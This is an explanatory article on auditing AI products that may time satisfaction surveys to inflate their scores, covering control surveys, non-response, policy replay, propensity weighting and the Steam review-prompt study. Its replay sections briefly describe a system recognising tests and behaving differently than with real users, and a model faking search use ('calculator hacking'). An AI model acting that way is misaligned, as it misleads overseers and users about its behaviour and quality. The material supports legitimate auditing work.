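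If an auditor adds control surveys to the usual ones, some people will see two within a few days. That could raise the control ratings and hide part of a real difference. If only the control surveys are subject to a minimum interval, the system will collect more ratings from people who saw a survey recently, which can raise its ratings and exaggerate the difference. The simplest remedy is a single minimum interval that counts both kinds of survey. The effect is too small to explain a difference of 17.5 points, but it could matter in an audit designed to detect a difference of 5.

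The same research shows why both sets of ratings must be collected with the same form. At first, anyone who gave fewer than five stars saw a second page with questions about what had gone wrong. In a randomised experiment with about 8,000 users, removing that page significantly reduced the share of five-star ratings, perhaps because some people had learned to give five stars to avoid the extra questions.

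How busy someone is can also affect the rating. People with another meeting within five minutes were slightly less likely to respond, and they gave lower ratings. A system that waits until users are free might therefore collect higher ratings without selecting sessions that went well. Recording its decisions wouldn't show which of these it was selecting for, because the moments it would have picked are still ones when users are free. If the system is waiting for users to be free, the operator can declare that rule, and the auditor can compare ratings from moments when users were equally free.

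### When most people don't answer

Showing surveys at random doesn't produce a random sample of ratings, because people choose whether to answer. In the meeting study, everyone in a selected meeting got the survey, but only 3% of the meetings in the data had more than one rating.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, show how much damage this can do. They compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first Covid vaccinations:

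| Survey | How it found people | Answers | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Random sample of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random sample of households with a known phone number or email | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people, another case of the Big Data Paradox. The smallest survey's margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. So if a small, careful set of control surveys disagrees with a much larger set of ratings from the system, the size of the larger set is no reason to believe it.

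Both large surveys also began with a random draw. The Household Pulse invited roughly a million people per wave, and only about 7% or 8% answered, compared with about half of those Axios-Ipsos invited. The errors may also come from people the surveys couldn't reach and from differences in the questions, so Bradley and colleagues can't attribute the errors to non-response alone. But control surveys with a 10% response rate resemble the Household Pulse more than Axios-Ipsos.

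Smaller surveys can also be badly wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the official figure. Yang and colleagues found that a designed survey in India with about 2,700 answers overestimated vaccination by 14 points on average, compared with 37 for the Facebook survey there. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (Von Glasenapp, 2025) compared German surveys with official records. For adults under 60, 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the records, and every telephone or web survey based on a random sample overestimated vaccination.

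An audit has one advantage over these surveys, because it compares two groups that may have similar non-response. The error from non-response in a single group is

true average − average among those who answer = (1 − r) × (average among those who don't − average among those who do)

where r is the response rate. *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, a 2019 paper on surveys inside software products, uses the left side as its definition of non-response bias, and the right side follows from splitting the users into those who answer and those who don't. If the error is the same for the system's surveys and the control surveys, it cancels when the auditor subtracts one average from the other.

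The danger is that the system's choice of moment changes who answers. Consider two products in which 70% of all users are satisfied. In the first, our running example, 40% of the satisfied users and 60% of the others answer. The second ignores satisfaction but waits until users have time to spare, when half of all users answer. At random moments, 10% of its satisfied users and 30% of the others answer.

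| | Response rate | Good ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, system's surveys | 42.5% | 82.4% |
| Running example, control surveys | 46% | 60.9% |
| Waits for spare time, system's surveys | 50% | 70% |
| Waits for spare time, control surveys | 16% | 43.8% |

In both products, the ratio of good to bad ratings is three times as high in the system's surveys as in the control surveys. In the running example, this exactly matches the ratio between the trigger rates, so differences in willingness to answer distorted both scores but didn't affect this comparison. In the second product, the entire difference comes from who answers, and an auditor can't distinguish the two cases using the ratings alone.

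The response rates are close together in the running example and far apart in the product that waits for spare time, which should make an auditor suspicious of that product's ratings gap. But similar response rates don't prove that a ratings gap is reliable. If 16% of everyone had answered when they had time to spare, the second product's response rates would have matched exactly and its ratings would not have changed.

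### Weights, reminders and bounds

Weighting answers to account for users' unequal willingness to respond, as *USM* did, can correct for differences that the log records. This is easier with a trigger log than in most surveys because the log also describes the sessions of people who ignored the survey. The auditor should weight the system's ratings and the control ratings in the same way, using only what happened before the survey.

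Von Glasenapp found that weighting generally made the German estimates more accurate. But the Household Pulse estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May 2021, after weighting by education, race and other characteristics. Weights help only if people with similar log records are about equally satisfied whether or not they answer. Weighting also reduces precision. It left the Household Pulse's 75,000 answers about as precise as 16,000 unweighted ones, before counting any bias.

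Random reminders give the auditor some evidence about people who don't answer at first. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of researchers, randomly varied both payments and reminders so that its authors could use the differences in response to correct for non-response. In a survey audit, suppose 10% of people answer without a reminder and 60% of their ratings are good. In a randomly chosen group that gets a reminder, 20% answer and 65% of the ratings are good. The extra respondents must then have given 70% good ratings:

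(0.20 × 65% − 0.10 × 60%) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 70%

This calculation assumes that a reminder doesn't discourage anyone from answering or change the rating of someone who would have answered anyway. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) makes a related point about payments: few studies separate the people a payment persuades from those who would have responded anyway, so a change in who answers can be mistaken for a change in people's answers. The calculation also provides no information about the 80% who ignored the reminder.

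The auditor can put bounds on the true share of satisfied users without assuming anything about those who don't answer. If 10% of users answer and 70% of them are satisfied, the true share could be as low as 7%, if everyone who didn't answer was unhappy, or as high as 97%, if they were all happy. If 87.5% of those who answer are satisfied instead, the range is about 9% to 99%, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. With equal response rates in both groups, more than 85% of users would have to answer before the ranges no longer overlapped.

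Few in-product surveys get that many answers, so auditors need a less extreme check. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) calculates how many missing cases it would take to reverse a test result, and tries the method on a customer satisfaction survey. Auditors can use a simple version here. Suppose 820 people in each group see a survey and 82 answer, giving 72 good ratings in the system's group and 57 in the control group. The difference is significant (z ≈ 2.9). But if just 25 of the 738 people in the control group who didn't answer had done so, all giving good ratings, the difference would no longer be significant.

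A mixed group of 25 extra respondents would have changed the original result much less, so this doesn't make that result worthless, but it does suggest putting more effort into reaching the people who didn't respond. The auditor could pick 100 of them at random from each group and follow up by phone or offer payment. If 80 of the 100 answered, the range between the bounds for that group would shrink from 90 points to 18, apart from sampling error. Askalidis and Malthouse raise the possibility that payment makes people rate more generously, so the offer should be the same in both groups.

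## Would the system have asked if the user had seemed unhappy?

Control surveys depend on users' responses, and most users don't respond. Counterfactual replay needs no new responses because the auditor reruns the trigger policy on logged situations and checks whether it would show a survey.

An auditor can rerun the policy on the logged situations, unchanged, to check that the operator's declared version produced the log. The auditor can also change a thank-you to a complaint and rerun the policy to see whether it becomes less likely to trigger a survey. A related method uses the logged ratings to estimate the score a different trigger policy would have produced.

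### Does the declared version reproduce the log?

If the policy is a fixed rule or a trained model, the auditor reruns it on a stored situation and compares the resulting propensity with the logged one. The auditor then uses the logged random draw to get the decision.

With a language model, the auditor estimates the propensity by running the model many times on the same situation and counting how often it triggers the survey. A single real decision can't confirm an estimate of 6%, so the auditor checks the estimates against thousands of decisions together. If the replayed propensity in situation i is p_i, the log should contain about Σp_i surveys, with a standard deviation of √(Σp_i(1 − p_i)). In the running example of 10,000 sessions, the expected count is 480 surveys, with a standard deviation of 21.

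Matching the total number of surveys isn't enough, because the operator could hand over a clean version of the system that asks in 4.8% of sessions regardless of satisfaction. With the invented predictor that is right 75% of the time, that version should produce about 288 surveys in the 6,000 sessions with high predicted satisfaction and 192 in the other 4,000. The real log has 330 and 150. That difference is too large to be chance, so a different policy almost certainly produced the log.

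The operator may not know about the difference. Many operators rent their model from a provider, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what a provider can change under the same model name without the customer seeing it, including model size, numerical precision, the system prompt and the amount of reasoning. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the published model. Providers may also release a new version under an old name without notice. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI returns a "system_fingerprint" value to help customers track such changes. A trigger log should store this value.

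If the log also contains the random seed, the auditor can check the model's text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the way most serving software picks each token. The model gives every possible token a score, the software adds random noise multiplied by a temperature setting T, and the token with the highest total wins. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with a trusted copy of the model can recompute the totals and calculate

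gap = (score + T × noise for the verifier's token) − (score + T × noise for the provider's token)

The gap is zero when both pick the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens. A wrong model or setting raises the average gap. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4-bit precision. With a small Llama model, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. That change was harder to detect in a larger model when the honest runs came from two different types of graphics chip.

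Karvonen and colleagues mention that some companies serving the Kimi K2 model reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on rough measures of tool calling. An agent shows a survey by calling a tool, so a mismatch like this could change the trigger rate without anyone intending it.

### Replaying real conversations at scale

OpenAI has replayed past ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut each conversation off at a randomly chosen user message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these predicted rates with the rates in real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, none related to surveys.

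Predicted and actual rates generally agreed to within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the kind of traffic were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors, and without the error it added, the worst would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect their sampling software, which differed from the software that served real users.

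If a survey auditor finds a mismatch, the declared version or the replay setup may be wrong. To find out which, the auditor can collect fresh decisions from the live product and replay them immediately. If the replays match the fresh decisions but not the old log, the setup is probably fine and the policy has probably changed. If they match neither, replays with edited messages aren't trustworthy yet.

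### Why the same model can decide differently

At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks its highest-scoring token, so it should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

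The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process several users' requests in one batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the model's numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant code to use the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds instead of 26.

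This approach has spread to common serving software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one version, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM, another popular system, has also adopted it. *LLM-42* itself lets the model generate text at full speed, then checks the text and rolls back if it finds a mismatch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed alone isn't enough for an exact replay, because the seed controls only the random choice between tokens.

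The replay has to use the production settings. Setting the temperature to zero would make the results easier to reproduce, but it would hide strategic timing. Suppose the model asks for feedback 6% of the time when the user is pleased and 2% of the time when the user is displeased. Not asking is more likely in both cases, so at temperature zero the model would never ask. With some models, the auditor can't change the temperature anyway. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, according to documentation cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026).

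If the provider reveals token probabilities and the decision depends on a single token, the auditor can read the propensity directly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such probabilities vary between identical runs of four fairly small models. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, which helps when trigger rates are only a few percent. But many models write out their reasoning first, and the final probability depends on that reasoning, so the auditor has to rerun it as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites evidence that longer outputs vary more between runs.

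### Changing only the signs of satisfaction

Replaying unedited sessions can show that the policy triggers surveys more often in satisfying sessions, but those sessions differ from the others in many ways. If the auditor changes one sign of satisfaction and nothing else, any change in the probability of a survey must come from that edit.

Researchers use similar edits to look for bias. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models answer the first messages of real chats again with a different name stored for the user. Answers vary from run to run, so they compared many answers instead of single pairs. They also found that tiny edits can matter for no obvious reason. In one request for project ideas, ChatGPT's answers differed with the user's name, but changing "5" to "some" in the request removed the difference.

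An auditor therefore also needs placebo edits, which change the wording but not the user's mood. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that switching the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of 919 medical exam cases, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone isn't good evidence of gender bias. They then added placebo edits to an earlier study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests were still significant. The same approach did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so adding placebo edits doesn't eliminate every effect.

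Counting changed decisions would be especially misleading for surveys. Suppose the auditor runs each version once. Two pleased versions, each with a propensity of 6%, will get different decisions in 11.3% of pairs (2 × 0.06 × 0.94). A pleased version at 6% and a displeased one at 2% will differ in only 7.8% (0.06 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.94), so the edit that leaves the user pleased would seem to have the larger effect. The average difference in propensity avoids this problem because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. It is zero for the first pair and 4 percentage points for the second.

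A test could go as follows:

1. Pick eligible situations at random from the log, whether or not a survey followed.
2. Write a pleased and a displeased version of the user's last message in each. Keep everything the declared rule uses the same, such as the number of turns and the time since the last survey.
3. Write a placebo version that rewords the pleased message, changing about as many words as the displeased version does.
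4. Run every version many times with the production settings, in random order, and record how often the policy asks for a rating. Users never see these surveys.
5. For each situation, subtract the displeased version's trigger rate from the pleased version's. Average these differences and calculate a 95% interval from how much they vary between situations.
6. Do the same for the placebo. Its average should be close to zero.

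Nobody seems to have published such a test on a survey trigger, so the numbers below are invented. They show how many surveys the policy triggered in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Situation | Pleased | Pleased, reworded | Displeased | Pleased minus displeased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 73 | 21 | 43 |
| 2 | 51 | 39 | 18 | 33 |
| 3 | 92 | 96 | 30 | 62 |
| 4 | 40 | 33 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 66 | 81 | 15 | 51 |
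| 6 | 35 | 32 | 27 | 8 |
| 7 | 78 | 64 | 13 | 65 |
| 8 | 54 | 56 | 12 | 42 |
| Average | 60 | 59.3 | 20 | 40 |

The average difference is 40 per 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The eight differences have a standard deviation of 20.3 per 1,000, so the standard error is 20.3/√8, or 7.2 per 1,000. With only eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the average, from 2.3 to 5.7 points. The placebo's average difference is 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 0.9, so this policy reacts to the user's mood and not just to any change in wording.

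The auditor would get a more precise estimate by using more situations and fewer runs of each. The comparison of pleased and displeased versions took 16,000 runs. Using the same number of runs to test 400 situations, with 20 runs per version, would reduce the margin of error from 1.7 points to about 0.6, because the user's mood affects the policy more in some situations than in others. If the policy is a trained model that outputs its probability of asking, one run per version is enough.

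The auditor can repeat the test with other signs, such as a complaint earlier in the conversation or a failed software test, because a policy that is unaffected by "thanks" might be strongly affected by a failed software test.

### When an edit changes more than the mood

A complaint often means the work isn't finished, so an agent that receives "That didn't fix it" may reasonably keep working before it asks for a rating. Both versions of the user's message should therefore end the session, so that this delay isn't mistaken for strategic timing. The pleased user could write "That fixed it, I'm done for today", and the displeased user "That didn't fix it, I'm done for today".

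The auditor should also let the agent write a new reply before it decides whether to ask for feedback. A stored reply like "Glad that worked!" makes no sense after a complaint, and the agent might react to the contradiction.

Edited text can also look different from what real users write, especially if a language model does the editing. *RATE* (2024), which studies models that score AI responses, addresses this by rewriting a text to change one attribute, rewriting the result to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites without using the original. In a survey audit, a language model would turn a pleased message into a displeased one, then turn that back into a pleased one. If the language model tends to tidy up spelling, it does so in both rewrites, and the effect should cancel out on average.

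Unnatural text may also let the audited system recognise a test. It might then ask for feedback regardless of the user's mood during replays, but selectively with real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, which is a good reason to edit real conversations instead of inventing new ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes generating several candidate messages for a test and using the one that looks most like real use. An auditor could choose the wording of a complaint in the same way.

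Replaying the logged messages unchanged offers a partial check. If the replays reproduce the log's uneven trigger rates, the system isn't hiding its behaviour during replay, at least when the messages are unedited. If the replays show even rates instead, the auditor needs to find out why.

### What would a different policy have scored?

An operator that learns its score is inflated will want to know what the score would have been under a fairer policy. The log contains ratings only for surveys that users saw, so the auditor can't calculate that score simply by running a new policy on the log.

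Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) solved a similar problem for Yahoo!'s front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. The page highlighted one news article for each visitor. For some visitors, Yahoo! picked the article at random from a pool of about 20 and logged whether they clicked. To evaluate another policy, the researchers checked which article it would have picked for each event in this log. They kept the events where that was the article the visitor saw and discarded the rest. The click rate among the events they kept was their estimate for the new policy.

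With K articles, each event has a 1 in K chance of a match, whoever the visitor is, so the matching events are a fair sample of all visits. Li and colleagues tested the method on about 40 million events from ten days in 2009, and the estimates came very close to the click rates of a policy that was serving other visitors at the time.

The basic method depends on the logged choices being random. If Yahoo! had shown sports articles only to sports fans, a new policy that showed them to everyone would have matched the log only for sports fans, and its estimated click rate would have been too high. A survey system's own ratings have the same flaw because they come only from moments the system chose, so the auditor should use control surveys. In the running example, 96 of the 2,000 control surveys came at moments when the system would have asked, and 87.5% of those users were satisfied. To evaluate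 any other policy, the auditor can find which of the same 2,000 moments it would have picked and average the ratings from those moments.

This wastes most of the data, as at Yahoo!, where 19 out of 20 events went unused. If the auditor knows the new policy's propensities, they can instead keep all 2,000 ratings and weight each by the policy's propensity in that situation. In the running example, the estimate is still 87.5%, but its standard error falls from 3.4 points to about 0.5.

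Li and colleagues also had trouble with rules that nobody had logged, such as an editor's decision to force an article onto the page temporarily. These rules affected all policies about equally, so the researchers could still compare the policies. That may not be true in a survey audit. An unlogged rule that suppresses surveys after a handoff to a human would mostly remove unhappy users, and it would affect some policies far more than others.

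A policy that learns from its ratings is harder to replay. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) point out in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* that the policy receives only about one event in K, so conditions seem to change K times faster than they did. A longer log doesn't help, because the extra events come from later, when conditions have changed again.

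### Weighting ratings by the propensity

An auditor without control surveys can sometimes correct the system's own ratings. The method, inverse-propensity weighting, counts each rating as one divided by the probability that the system would ask for it. If y_i is 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one, and π_i is the propensity in that situation, then

estimated satisfaction = Σ(y_i / π_i) / Σ(1 / π_i)

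A session with a propensity of 0.02 has a one in 50 chance of a survey, so each rating from such a session stands for about 50 sessions. In the running example, the 420 good ratings stand for 420/0.06 = 7,000 sessions, and the 60 bad ones for 60/0.02 = 3,000. The estimate is 7,000 out of 10,000, or 70%, which is the true figure, and the auditor can calculate it without knowing how satisfied the unsurveyed users were.

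The same ratings can also show what another policy would have scored if each is weighted by the new propensity divided by the old one. A policy that surveyed 6% of the satisfied users and 5% of the others would have collected 420 × 6/6 = 420 good ratings and 60 × 5/2 = 150 bad ones, for a score of 73.7%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The weighted estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of 480 ratings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 bad ratings, which have to represent 3,000 sessions.

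The propensities also have to be right. If the software uses 6% and 2% but logs 4.8% every time, all the weights are equal and the estimate stays at 87.5%. If an auditor estimates the propensities by replay and gets 2.5% where the true value is 2%, the weighted count of unsatisfied sessions falls from 3,000 to 2,400 and the result rises to 74.5%. Even correct weights adjust only for when the system asks, not for whether the user answers.

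### Users the system never asks

As in the earlier example of users who repeated a request, weighting cannot account for users who had no chance of being surveyed. Suppose the system never surveys 1,000 of the 3,000 unsatisfied users and treats everyone else as before. It collects 420 good ratings and, on average, 40 bad ones. After weighting, these represent 7,000 and 2,000 sessions, so the estimate is 77.8%.

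If the log records the propensity of every decision opportunity, the auditor can at least see that 1,000 sessions had a propensity of zero. The estimate then covers only the other 9,000. The share of satisfied users across all 10,000 sessions is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many users in those 1,000 sessions were satisfied.

Under a fixed rule, the propensity to show a survey is always 1 or 0, and situations with a propensity of 0 produce no ratings. If a survey appears only after positive feedback, for example, the ratings contain no information about users who gave no positive feedback. Nicol and colleagues note that random logging avoids this problem, because every action then has some chance of being chosen in every situation. Control surveys give every eligible decision opportunity some chance of a survey.

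Very small propensities are nearly as bad. Suppose the system surveys the same 1,000 users with a probability of 0.1%. It will ask about one of them, and that one rating will count for 1,000 sessions. If the other ratings come out exactly as expected, the estimate depends on luck as follows:

| Surveys among the 1,000 users | Chance | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 37% | 70% |
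| 2 | 18% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 58.3% |

Auditors can limit the largest weights to keep a few ratings from dominating the estimate. This makes the estimate steadier, but it gives too little weight to users the system avoids surveying and moves the result back towards the inflated score.

Replay can't always distinguish a tiny propensity to ask from zero. If the policy never asks in 1,000 runs of a situation, its true propensity could still be as high as about 0.3%. The auditor should report how much of the estimate depends on such situations.

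### What a replay can't bring back

A stored conversation may not include everything that affected an agent's decision, such as the state of a database, a file it edited or its memory of earlier sessions. Williams and colleagues tried to reconstruct such conditions for OpenAI employees' coding sessions by having a second model imitate the tools. They then asked GPT-5.4 to tell real continuations from simulated ones. At first it picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An outside auditor would need a lot of help from the operator to do the same.

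An auditor who can run the policy but has no access to stored conversations could run it on public ones. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An auditor can use public conversations to see how a policy reacts to a complaint, but not to determine whether that policy produced a particular log.

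Replay also requires the original model. An operator that rents its model usually can't keep a copy, so once the provider retires that version, nobody outside the provider can run it again. The operator could run the paired test on each version while it is in use and store the results for a later audit.

Even a perfect replay shows only whether the system would have asked at that moment. Eloundou and colleagues point out that nobody can replay a whole chat after changing it, because the user might have responded differently to the new reply. If the policy doesn't ask right after a complaint, the agent might still have solved the problem two turns later and asked then, or the user might have left without seeing a survey. An auditor could have a language model play the user from that point on, but the test would then depend on how well the model imitates unhappy people. In early experiments,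 Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were predicting misbehaviour in single replies, whereas a survey can come at any later turn.

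## What can an outsider find without the log?

A journalist or a customer can look for traces of the trigger in public ratings, or use the product while posing as happy and unhappy users and count the surveys that appear. They can't read the trigger log, add control surveys or replay the trigger policy.

### A jump at three hours

Steam is an online store for PC games, run by the company Valve. Players can post reviews that either recommend a game or don't, and each review shows how long its author had played when they wrote it. On 30 October 2019, Valve released software that prompts players to review a game they have recently played. Valve doesn't publish how much playing time triggers the prompt, and it doesn't label the reviews that were prompted.

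*Ask More, Hear Less* worked out the threshold from 21.6 million public reviews of 315 popular games. The clearest evidence is the number of reviews written in two neighbouring minutes of playing time:

| | At 179 minutes | At 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 3,255 | 3,390 |
| After the prompt | 2,316 | 11,163 |

After the launch, there were 4.25 times as many reviews in the half hour just above the three-hour threshold as in the half hour just below it, compared with 0.97 times before the launch. To check that the jump wasn't a fluke, the researchers randomly split the games in half 40 times and searched one half for the largest jump. It was at 180 minutes every time, and the other half had a similar jump there.

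They then measured how the prompt changed the share of positive reviews, using a method called difference in discontinuities. They measured the jump in that share at three hours, both before and after the launch, and subtracted the earlier jump from the later one. Comparing reviews just above and just below three hours in the same period helps separate the prompt's effect from everything else that changed over time, including the pandemic. Subtracting the earlier jump accounts for any difference between the two groups that existed without the prompt.

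Within 30 minutes of the threshold, they fitted this model to each period:

positive = a + τ × above + b₁ × (p − 180) + b₂ × (p − 180) × above

p is the playing time in minutes, "above" is 1 from 180 minutes on and 0 before, and a is a separate starting level for each game. The b terms allow opinion to change gradually with playing time, with different slopes before and after 180 minutes, and τ is the sudden jump at 180 minutes.

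The jump grew by 6.6 percentage points, from 0.8 before the launch to 7.4 after it. The result hardly changed when the researchers used windows of 10 to 60 minutes. We can attribute the whole increase to the prompt only if we assume that nothing else specific to three hours of play changed at the launch.

The extra reviews were overwhelmingly positive. Just below the threshold, 85.9% of reviews recommended the game. If players above the threshold would have volunteered reviews at the same rate as those just below it, about 3.25 of every 4.25 reviews above it were extra, and 96.4% of those were positive. Under other assumptions about the volunteers, the figure ranges from 94.2% to 99.4%.

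### A score that barely falls

The prompt also made the score less responsive to changes in opinion. The researchers used reviews written in the first two hours of play, before this prompt can appear, as a proxy for those changes. They estimated how much of a month's change in those early reviews also appeared in reviews written later in play.

| Reviews written at | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
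|---|---|---|
| 2–3 hours | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 3–4 hours | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Before the launch, when the positive share of early reviews fell by 10 points, the positive share at three to four hours fell by about 7.3 points. After the launch, it fell by only 1.8 points. The researchers repeated the comparison at other cutoffs between 2 and 12 hours and found no similar change.

Steam also gives games labels such as "Very Positive", with boundaries at fixed percentages. The researchers applied those boundaries to the reviews just above the threshold. In months when early reviews turned sharply down, the rating dropped a level 42% of the time before the launch and 12% of the time afterwards. Just below the threshold, the figure went from 47% to 41%. With only 72 such months before the launch and 32 after it, chance could explain the difference between the two groups.

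Part of the lost movement is arithmetic. For a score R, a small change in the log odds of a positive review moves the score by

change in R = R × (1 − R) × change in log odds

At 86% positive, R × (1 − R) is 0.12, and at 94% it is 0.056, so the same shift in opinion moves the higher score less than half as far. This accounts for about half of the difference. The other half comes from the extra reviewers, who in a game's worst months reacted about half as strongly as volunteers.

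The score across all reviews still fell around failures that developers acknowledged, such as outages or lost progress. It fell by 2.9 points after the launch, compared with 1.0 before, although only 25 usable failures came after the launch. Scores in early reviews didn't fall around these failures in either period. The weaker response therefore concerns new players' opinions and may not extend to other problems.

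The researchers expect feedback buttons on AI assistants to have similar effects, but they have no data on those buttons. If they are right, a satisfaction score could look steady while users were becoming less happy, which would be a concern for an operator who watches the score for signs of trouble.

### Did Valve pick a flattering moment?

The study shows that outsiders can measure a prompt's effect on a score without the company's help, but not that Valve chose three hours to make games look good.

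The jump comes from comparing prompted reviews with volunteered ones. Players who review only when asked may be happier than those who volunteer, much like the retail customers who reviewed products after an email. A prompt at a random moment might have raised the positive share just as much. Isolating the effect of timing would require comparing prompts at different moments, including some before unhappy players had given up.

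A rough version of that comparison is possible among people who kept playing, because Steam has further prompts at 10 and 30 hours and beyond. The additional reviews were about 97% positive at 3 to 10 hours, 98% at 10 to 30 hours and 96% after 30 hours. Later timing seems to have made little difference, but nobody got this prompt in the first three hours, when players who dislike a game are most likely to quit.

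Valve said its goal was to "make reviewing easier and include more voices in the system". It also discloses that it may ask players to update a negative review if they kept playing after posting it. That request depends on the rating, but it isn't strategic timing as defined here because Valve discloses it.

Few AI products would leave as clear a trace as Steam, which publishes every review along with the playing time that triggers the prompt. Satisfaction scores for AI products are usually private, and if a survey appears after a user says thank you, outsiders have no published number to check for a jump. App store reviews are public and dated, so an outsider might notice more and better reviews after an app adopts timing software such as ContextSDK, but anything else in the same update could also explain the change.

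### Sending in happy and frustrated users

Scripted users avoid this problem because the tester decides who seems happy. The tester runs one script of a satisfied user and one of a frustrated user many times on the live product, then counts the surveys each script triggers. This method resembles the paired replay test but needs no access to the trigger policy.

The idea has a long history outside AI. Fair-housing groups send matched pairs of testers to the same landlord to see whether the landlord treats both testers the same. Researchers use automated accounts, often called sock puppets, to study which ads, prices and recommendations online platforms show different people.

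For a survey prompt, a test could go like this:

1. Choose tasks the product usually handles well. Write a content and a frustrated version of the user's messages, with the same number of turns and the same ending.
2. Use a new account for each session, so that an earlier survey can't block a later one, and assign the scripts at random.
3. Mix the two scripts over the same days, in case the operator changes the trigger rate during the test.
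4. Wait equally long at the end of every session and record whether a survey appears. Leave it unanswered, because invented ratings would contaminate the operator's score.
5. Compare the share of sessions with a survey.

To detect a policy that reacts to errors instead of tone, the tester can add tasks that the product usually fails and compare them with similar tasks that it completes.

The test needs many sessions because most end without a survey. The table uses the same formula as the comparison with control surveys, again with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

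| Trigger rate, content | Trigger rate, frustrated | Sessions per script | Surveys expected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 370 | 30 |
| 6% | 4% | 1,860 | 186 |
| 0.6% | 0.2% | 3,900 | 31 |

At the running example's rates of 6% and 2%, the tester needs about 750 sessions, or 375 per script. These sessions should produce about 22 surveys for content users and 7 or 8 for frustrated ones. With counts that small, an exact test is safer than the usual approximation, but it requires about 420 sessions per script.

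Surveys are rare in the last row. Detecting a three-to-one ratio takes about 30 surveys whatever the trigger rate, so a tenth of the rate requires ten times as many sessions. The rates in that row average near Claude Code's built-in rate of one eligible session in 200, and running 7,800 sessions with a coding agent would be expensive.

Random assignment means that differences between real users can't explain the result. But a script may be much blunter than a real person. A policy that reacts strongly to "this is useless, goodbye" may barely react to a user who just closes the window, so the test can't show how far the score is inflated. The system might also detect the scripted users, and the product's terms may forbid automated accounts.

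A tester also needs to know the declared rule. If a company has set Intercom's Fin to send its survey after positive feedback, the script with a contented customer will get far more surveys even though Fin is following its rule. Outsiders may not be able to see that setting.

### "Every customer is sent an invitation"

An outsider who finds a suspicious pattern can ask the company to explain it. In 2020, the British consumer organisation Which? asked Sykes Holiday Cottages about its ratings on the review site Trustpilot (*Did travel companies pay their way to better ratings on Trustpilot?*). Sykes had received more than 5,000 five-star ratings between March and mid-May, although its cottages were closed because of the coronavirus. At the time, Which? was receiving many complaints that Sykes refused refunds for stays it had cancelled.

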